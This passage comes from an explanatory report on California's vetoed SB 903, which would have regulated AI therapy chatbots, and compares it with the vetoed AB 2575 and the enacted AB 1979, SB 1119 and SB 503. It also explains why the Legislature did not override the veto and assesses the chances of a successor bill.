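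Both arguments are reasonable, and a better rule would take something from each. For example, the law could have let AI move a patient up the list immediately but required approval before it moved anyone down or turned them away. That would have protected patients from the worst mistakes without delaying urgent care. The enrolled bill treated both kinds of decision the same way, so Newsom had a point about screening, but a narrower one than his wording suggests.

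### Lobbying and reactions

There is little public evidence of who lobbied Newsom over SB 903 in September. The California Behavioral Health Association had urged him to sign it when it passed. The seven opponents were still on record against it, but none seems to have published a request for a veto. In early September, Vargas interviewed therapists and AI developers who thought the technology could still be useful as a support tool. SB 903 allowed that use, so their view doesn't show whether they supported or opposed the bill.

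Unions lobbied openly on AI in general. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reported that labor leaders wanted Newsom to sign nine AI bills and had warned that his decisions would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven and vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

One of the two was almost certainly AB 2575, a bill on clinicians who override AI. The other may have been SB 903, but the National Union of Healthcare Workers, which sponsored it, isn't among the five organizations Johnson names as cosponsors of bills on the list.

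Union leaders mostly celebrated. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called it "a historic day in California". Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation, was also pleased but said there was still work to do, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare". Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson the new laws were a big win, but she was unhappy about the vetoes. Pillion has a hoarse voice and had struggled with software that scores how empathetic she sounds.

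Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026) is a copy of Johnson's story for the news site CalMatters, with what appears to be its original headline. CalMatters later changed "only some" to "most".

Padilla, the bill's sponsors and the technology groups that had opposed it apparently issued no public statements on the veto in the days that followed. Bihorac gave the most detailed response from a clinician. She had written about SB 903 the day before the veto, alongside an article by Joshua Sharfstein in *JAMA Health Forum* on the conditions under which AI agents should enter medicine. She thinks his framework helps explain why such rules are hard to write, since they have to cover both the people around the technology and the patients it serves, and work in a clinic already under pressure.

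### The veto of AB 2575

AB 2575 would have let health care workers override AI's output without fear of retaliation. It would also have stopped companies that build or use an AI tool from defending themselves in court by blaming the worker who used it. In a press release from National Nurses United (2026) promoting the bill, Assembly member Liz Ortega said that most Californians want their nurse, "not a robot", to make the final call.

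Newsom vetoed it on the same day as SB 903, but for a different reason. Bihorac reports that Newsom objected to the role of the state Labor Commissioner, who would have handled retaliation complaints. To decide whether a hospital had wrongly punished a nurse for ignoring an AI warning, the commissioner might first have had to decide whether the nurse was right to ignore it. Newsom thought such questions about clinical standards were beyond the office's expertise. In his veto message, he didn't discuss the provision on blaming workers in court.

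That objection wouldn't have worked against SB 903, which gave enforcement to the licensing boards. The boards routinely judge clinical standards, although they know less about technology companies. So the two vetoes don't reflect the same objection to AI bills in health care.

Newsom's decisions on the three bills fit together awkwardly. He said he wanted to preserve professional judgment, and that day he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve it. But a therapist who disagrees with her employer's software may need protection from the employer, and SB 903 didn't offer any. AB 2575 addressed retaliation, but Newsom rejected it and, according to Bihorac, gave no opinion on the part about liability.

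### Breadth in the 2025 vetoes

The closest precedent for the SB 903 veto is Newsom's veto of AB 1064 on October 13, 2025. PYMNTS reported that the bill, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, among other things. According to Newsday (2025), Newsom said he strongly supported the bill's goal but that it imposed "such broad restrictions" that it might unintentionally ban minors from using companion chatbots at all.

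AB 1064 and SB 903 each allowed an activity only under a safety condition that might be impossible to meet in practice, so the condition could have worked as a ban. In AB 1064's case, no company can promise that a language model will never encourage a child to do something harmful, because the model can produce so many different replies. SB 903's approval rule was similarly impractical for live conversations with a therapy chatbot that the FDA hadn't cleared.

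Whether that's a flaw depends on the product. If a chatbot can't be made safe for children, a ban may be the right result, and many of SB 903's supporters would have been happy to see therapy chatbots disappear. Newsom argued in 2025 that you can't prepare young people for a world full of AI by keeping them from using it. That argument doesn't apply very well to SB 903, because a depressed adult isn't using a chatbot to prepare for the future. The better argument against SB 903 is that he may have no other help.

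In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower alternative, Padilla's SB 243, hours before vetoing a bill that would have restricted youth access to AI chatbots. Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots* called the pair of decisions a "split verdict" that followed weeks of lobbying. AB 1979 gave him a similar alternative in 2026, since it let him say he had protected clinicians' judgment without accepting SB 903's longer list of rules.

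He made a similar complaint about SB 7, a 2025 bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. National Law Review quotes his objection that it placed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". As with routine screening, he thought the Legislature had applied a rule meant for risky AI to harmless software as well. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) also reported that he called the rules overly broad.

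Breadth is a recurring objection, but it didn't decide every case. In 2026 the Legislature sent Newsom SB 947, a new version of SB 7. The California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed SB 903, complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom signed SB 947 on the day he vetoed SB 903. Three weeks earlier he had signed SB 1119, which requires independent safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children harmed by violations sue.

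He might have found those bills narrower than their predecessors, or he might have cared less about breadth by then. A veto for breadth didn't mean he would reject every later bill. In 2025 he had promised to develop a new children's bill, but he gave little guidance on what it should contain. Axios reported in *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it was unclear which changes to AB 1064 would satisfy him, and that his office hadn't answered a request for comment. SB 903's supporters faced similar uncertainty, and they couldn't count on him to be governor when they tried again.

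This kind of complaint is also common. The Santa Monica Daily Press carried a 2024 CalMatters tally showing that Newsom cited policy problems in a third of his vetoes. That category included both overly broad language and bills he disagreed with, so the tally doesn't show how often breadth alone was the reason.

### Did politics play a part?

Newsom was widely expected to run for president, and some observers saw this as a reason for his September decisions. Johnson suggested that the labor bills might improve Newsom's chances, and noted that Newsom had visited South Carolina, which Johnson described as the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary. Walters (2026) argued in *Gavin Newsom paddles to the political right with 3 notable vetoes* that Newsom had won favor with the right by rejecting bills on pensions, working from home and the environment. Walters wrote eight days before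 the SB 903 veto, so his column isn't evidence about it.

His theory wouldn't fit SB 903 well anyway. Fourteen Assembly Republicans and every Republican in the Senate voted for the bill, so vetoing it was not an obvious way to please conservatives. The veto might have pleased technology companies, telehealth firms, and the doctors' and hospitals' associations. But Newsom signed SB 947 the same day over the business lobby's objections, so he wasn't just doing what business wanted.

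Newsom also had political reasons to sign. CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law — or veto* (2026) reported that, of the 1,160 bills he had to decide, his team highlighted those on AI guardrails and those opposing President Trump. WilmerHale noted that leading AI executives met Trump in late September to endorse industry self-regulation. Signing a popular bill against AI therapists would have helped Newsom contrast himself with Trump.

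Lobbying or ambition could still have been a motive. But opponents and state staff had been giving the reasons in the veto message since the spring, and some of those reasons were good. A governor with no plans to run for president might also reject a bill that stopped family doctors from approving an AI-drafted plan to treat depression.

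## What became of the bill by December 2026, and what law applies instead?

SB 903 died at midnight on November 30, 2026, when California's two-year legislative session ended without an override of Newsom's veto. Its supporters would now need a new bill and a new governor's signature. For now, therapists, clinics and chatbot companies must follow older laws on licensing, privacy and chatbots, plus two laws that Newsom signed in September. Those two laws cover a fair amount of what SB 903 would have required of clinics, but they do little about AI therapy apps for adults.

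### A veto still listed as pending

LegiScan's last entry for the bill, dated September 30, is "In Senate. Consideration of Governor's veto pending." On December 4, CalMatters' page on the bill still showed that entry and listed the bill's status as "In Progress". A reader could easily conclude that the Senate might still revive the bill.

The entry is routine. After a veto, the house where the bill began enters the governor's objections in its journal and lists the bill for reconsideration. An override requires two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The houses don't have to hold an override vote and usually don't.

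*Considering vetoed bills in California* (Micheli, 2025) explains that the Legislature's joint rules allow 60 calendar days for an override vote, not counting days when both houses are in recess. If the governor vetoes a bill in the first fall of a session, most of those days come in the next year. For example, the tracking service LegiPlex lists a Senate bill that Newsom vetoed on October 13, 2025, as "Veto sustained" on March 2, 2026.

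The California Constitution ends the two-year session on November 30, 2026, even if part of the 60-day override period remains. Micheli writes that the chance to override any 2026 veto ends with the session. The veto of SB 903 then stands, and the bill can no longer become law, just like the one from 2025, even though its record has no "Veto sustained" entry.

### Why nobody overrode it

SB 903 passed with enough votes to override a veto, 13 above the two-thirds mark in the Senate and 20 above it in the Assembly. The August 31 deadline for passing bills did not bar an override, because the *California Constitution* (Justia) exempts "bills passed after being vetoed by the Governor".

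But the Legislature had begun its final recess on August 31, so it would have had to call itself back to Sacramento to vote on the bill. The general election was set for November 3 (California State Senate, 2026), with every Assembly seat and half the Senate seats on the ballot, and members would have had to interrupt their campaigns to return.

To override the veto, the Democrats who controlled both houses would also have had to vote against Newsom, a governor of their own party, which is harder than voting for a popular bill. CalMatters (2024) reported that an override would need legislative leaders to join the "political mutiny". Robert Rivas, already the Assembly speaker in 2024, declined to comment.

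California's Legislature last overrode the veto of a bill in July 1979. According to Micheli (2024), in *Data on California Veto Overrides*, the bill was AB 580, which restricted insurance sales by bank holding companies. It was the Legislature's second override of Governor Jerry Brown in 11 days, after one that gave state employees a retroactive pay raise. The last override of any kind came in February 1980, when the Legislature restored a spending item that Brown had struck out. The Los Angeles Times' *The governor’s all-powerful veto* (2021) counted 8,710 vetoes and no overrides in the four decades that followed.

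Legislators have occasionally tried to override a veto. In January 2012, Senate Republicans forced an override vote on a bill about local governments running state parks, and lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Republicans fail in rare attempt to override governor’s veto* (2012) reported that Darrell Steinberg, the Senate's Democratic leader, thought overrides were only for issues of "great importance" on which he and the Republican leader agreed. Mark Leno, another Democrat, also opposed the attempt but warned that legislators lose some of their power if they never use it.

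SB 903 might have met Steinberg's condition about agreement, since every Republican senator had voted for it. It's harder to argue that the bill was important enough to end the Legislature's 46-year habit of not overriding vetoes. None of its backers seems to have called for an override.

### The chances of a successor

The new Legislature convened on December 7, 2026. Any member can introduce a version of SB 903, but it would have a new number and have to pass every committee again. If the next governor signed an ordinary bill by the fall of 2027, it would take effect on January 1, 2028. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, and SB 903 passed by margins large enough for one.

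It is unclear whether Padilla or the sponsors will try again. On December 1, CalMatters' *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) described two senators' AI proposals for the coming months, neither of which is about therapy. Josh Becker wanted to regulate the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney wanted safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

Supporters have some reason to be hopeful. Newsom invited more work on the subject, and he had signed SB 947, on automated firing decisions, less than a year after vetoing its predecessor. But SB 947 went back to the governor who had explained his objections to the first version, while a successor to SB 903 would go to a different governor.

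The next governor is Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former US health secretary. He takes office on January 4, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *L.A. Times Reports Record Diversity in California Legislature as New Session Begins* (2026). In November 2026, Becerra called an 85-page report on AI safety from Newsom's administration "a starting point that I will build on". He said he intended to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

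These plans cover AI safety in general, and Becerra's remarks don't mention therapy or mental health. On November 11, CalMatters' *New governor begins the ‘Becerra era’ by making nice with Capitol Democrats* (2026) reported that he had avoided specifics about his priorities. He had promised a "partnership" with the Legislature, where SB 903 was popular, so he seems more likely to sign a bill on AI therapy than to reject the idea entirely. It is unclear whether he would accept a rule that a professional must approve AI's screening decisions.

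### What AB 1979 requires of clinics

AB 1979, by Assembly member Mia Bonta, is the enacted bill closest to SB 903. Newsom signed it on the day he vetoed SB 903. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported it. It was the more contested of the two bills, since the Assembly approved its final version 66 to 10.

The bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) sets no starting date, so the general rule applies. Bills enacted by October 2 take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the California State Assembly's calendar.

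From then on, a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed providers can exercise independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The requirement covers any AI system whose predictions, recommendations or analysis help with decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It would apply to software that ranks a clinic's waiting list by urgency, because the ranking affects when patients are seen, but not to appointment booking or reminders.

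The law doesn't define reasonable steps. A clinic would presumably break the rule if it ordered its therapists to follow the software's ranking. The case would be harder if the clinic let therapists depart from the ranking but gave them no time to look at the patients' answers.

AB 1979 also bars these organizations from letting AI "independently perform" any clinical function that legally requires a license, so a clinic can't let software diagnose depression by itself. The clinic can't use AI to guide unlicensed staff through such a function either, for instance by having a receptionist conduct therapy from a chatbot's prompts.

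The word "independently" in AB 1979 achieves much of what "review and approval" would have achieved in SB 903, with fewer unintended effects. Any suitably licensed provider can supply the human judgment, so a family doctor can use an AI-drafted plan to treat depression without a psychiatrist's approval. Whether AI may do screening depends on whether the task legally requires a license. AB 1979 doesn't list reserved functions, so a clinic has to check the licensing laws. If a receptionist may lawfully sort the waiting list, AI probably may too, as long as the clinicians remain free to overrule it.

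This arrangement avoids Newsom's objection to direct approval of routine screening decisions. But it lacks the protection SB 903 offered patients whom the software wrongly ranks last, because a clinician who can overrule a ranking may never look at it.

#### Who is outside it

AB 1979 doesn't bind a therapist in solo private practice, because she isn't a health facility, a clinic, a physician's office or a group practice. It may not bind therapists who share an office either, because it takes its definition of a group practice from an earlier law aimed at medical offices. SB 903 would have covered both solo therapists and those who share an office.

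A company that offers a chatbot directly to the public isn't on the list either, so it doesn't violate the ban on AI performing licensed functions even if its software treats people for depression at home. A licensing board would have to rely on the older laws against unlicensed practice.

Enforcement is uneven even for clinics. The two state medical boards can act against physicians who break the law. Other boards can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practicing without a license. But a clinic that merely pressures its therapists to follow the software isn't practicing without a license, and AB 1979 doesn't assign such cases to any agency.

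#### Health chatbots and confidentiality

The rest of AB 1979 does apply to chatbot companies. It extends the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act to businesses that offer a "health care chatbot" for managing health information or for diagnosing, treating or managing a medical condition. The term covers only chatbots that give human-like responses, use people's health information to support health services, and are marketed for that purpose. These businesses must keep medical information as confidential as a doctor would or face the act's penalties.

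This changes less for therapy apps than it seems to, because the act already covered apps and websites marketed for mental health. The new category mainly helps with chatbots for physical health, and with any mental health chatbot whose maker could argue it isn't an app or a website. A general chatbot remains outside the category if its maker doesn't market it for health, even if users tell it about their depression.

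Newsom also signed SB 503, which requires developers and users of clinical AI to look for biased effects and reduce them. The law would apply, for example, to a screening tool that underrates depression in one ethnic group, but it has no rule about a tool that underrates it in everyone.

### What SB 1119 does for minors

SB 1119, Padilla's own bill, amends his 2025 law on companion chatbots. Newsom signed it on September 10. It is named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, whose mother had testified for SB 903 in April. It fits his case much better than SB 903 did, because it concerns what a chatbot company must do for a teenager who confides in its product, whether or not anyone calls the product therapy.

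*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, by DLA Piper lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), describes the law's main duties. A company must carry out and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" for child users and submit to independent child safety audits. The lawyers write that no other state requires either from companion chatbot companies. The law also adds age verification and default limits on how long a child can chat.

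A company must alert a child's parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported the bill requiring this. SB 903 gave no one a right to sue, but under this law a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf (WilmerHale).

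SB 903 and SB 1119 might have clashed if Newsom had signed both. SB 1119 would have required a company offering therapy to teenagers to notice signs of self-harm, while SB 903 would have required a professional's approval before AI detected a patient's state of mind. SB 903's list of uses that needed no approval didn't include alerting parents, so a successor bill would need to add that exemption.

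Under the general rule, SB 1119 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, except for any duties it gives a later date. Its new protections are for minors, but the 2025 law's disclosure rule and suicide-prevention protocol still cover adults who use the same chatbot.

### SB 903 compared with current law

The table treats AB 1979 and SB 1119 as already in force. "Partly" means that existing law has a similar rule that is narrower, less certain or limited to some providers.

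| What SB 903 would have required | What applies without it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| No advertising of companion chatbots as therapists or therapy | AB 489 bans protected titles and wording that implies a licensed human provides the care | Partly |
| AI limited to support tasks unless a professional approves more | AB 1979 stops clinics from letting AI perform licensed functions independently; unlicensed-practice laws may reach others | Partly |
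| A professional's approval of AI diagnoses, treatment plans and therapeutic decisions | AB 1979, in clinics and medical offices | Partly |
| A professional's approval, or FDA permission, for therapeutic conversations with patients | AB 1979 in clinics; SB 243's disclosure and suicide-prevention rules for companion chatbots | Partly |
| A professional's approval of AI triage or screening | AB 1979 protects clinicians' freedom to disagree but doesn't require them to approve each result | Partly |
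| A professional's approval before AI detects emotions or mental states | No specific rule | No |
| Notice and consent before AI records or transcribes a session | The California Invasion of Privacy Act generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, but has no rule about explaining the AI's purpose | Partly |
| Psychotherapy data used only as the law allows | The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which AB 1979 extends to health care chatbots | Yes |
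| Employers responsible for deploying AI tools lawfully | AB 1979's duty to protect clinicians' judgment, in clinics and medical offices | Partly |
| No discipline under the act for faults in a tool the employer required | No equivalent | No |
| The state picks a licensing board when jurisdiction is unclear | No equivalent | No |

The missing protection for therapists matters less than it appears to from the table, because it would have covered only discipline under SB 903. Therapists lost more when the governor vetoed AB 2575, which would have banned retaliation. A therapist in a clinic can now cite AB 1979 when she disagrees with the software, but the law doesn't address what happens if her employer punishes her for it.

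The consent gap affects more people. A family therapist in private practice who uses an AI note-taker needs her client's agreement to record the session and must keep the transcript confidential. SB 903 would also have required her to tell the client that AI would process the recording, and why. Without that requirement, a client might agree to "a recording for my notes" and never learn that another company's software writes the notes. Many therapists will explain this anyway because it's good practice, but no law written for AI requires it.

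The veto left companies that sell AI therapists to adults in roughly the same legal position as in January 2026. SB 903 would have clearly barred them from calling their products "AI therapists." Whether they can use that name still depends on how a board or court reads AB 489.
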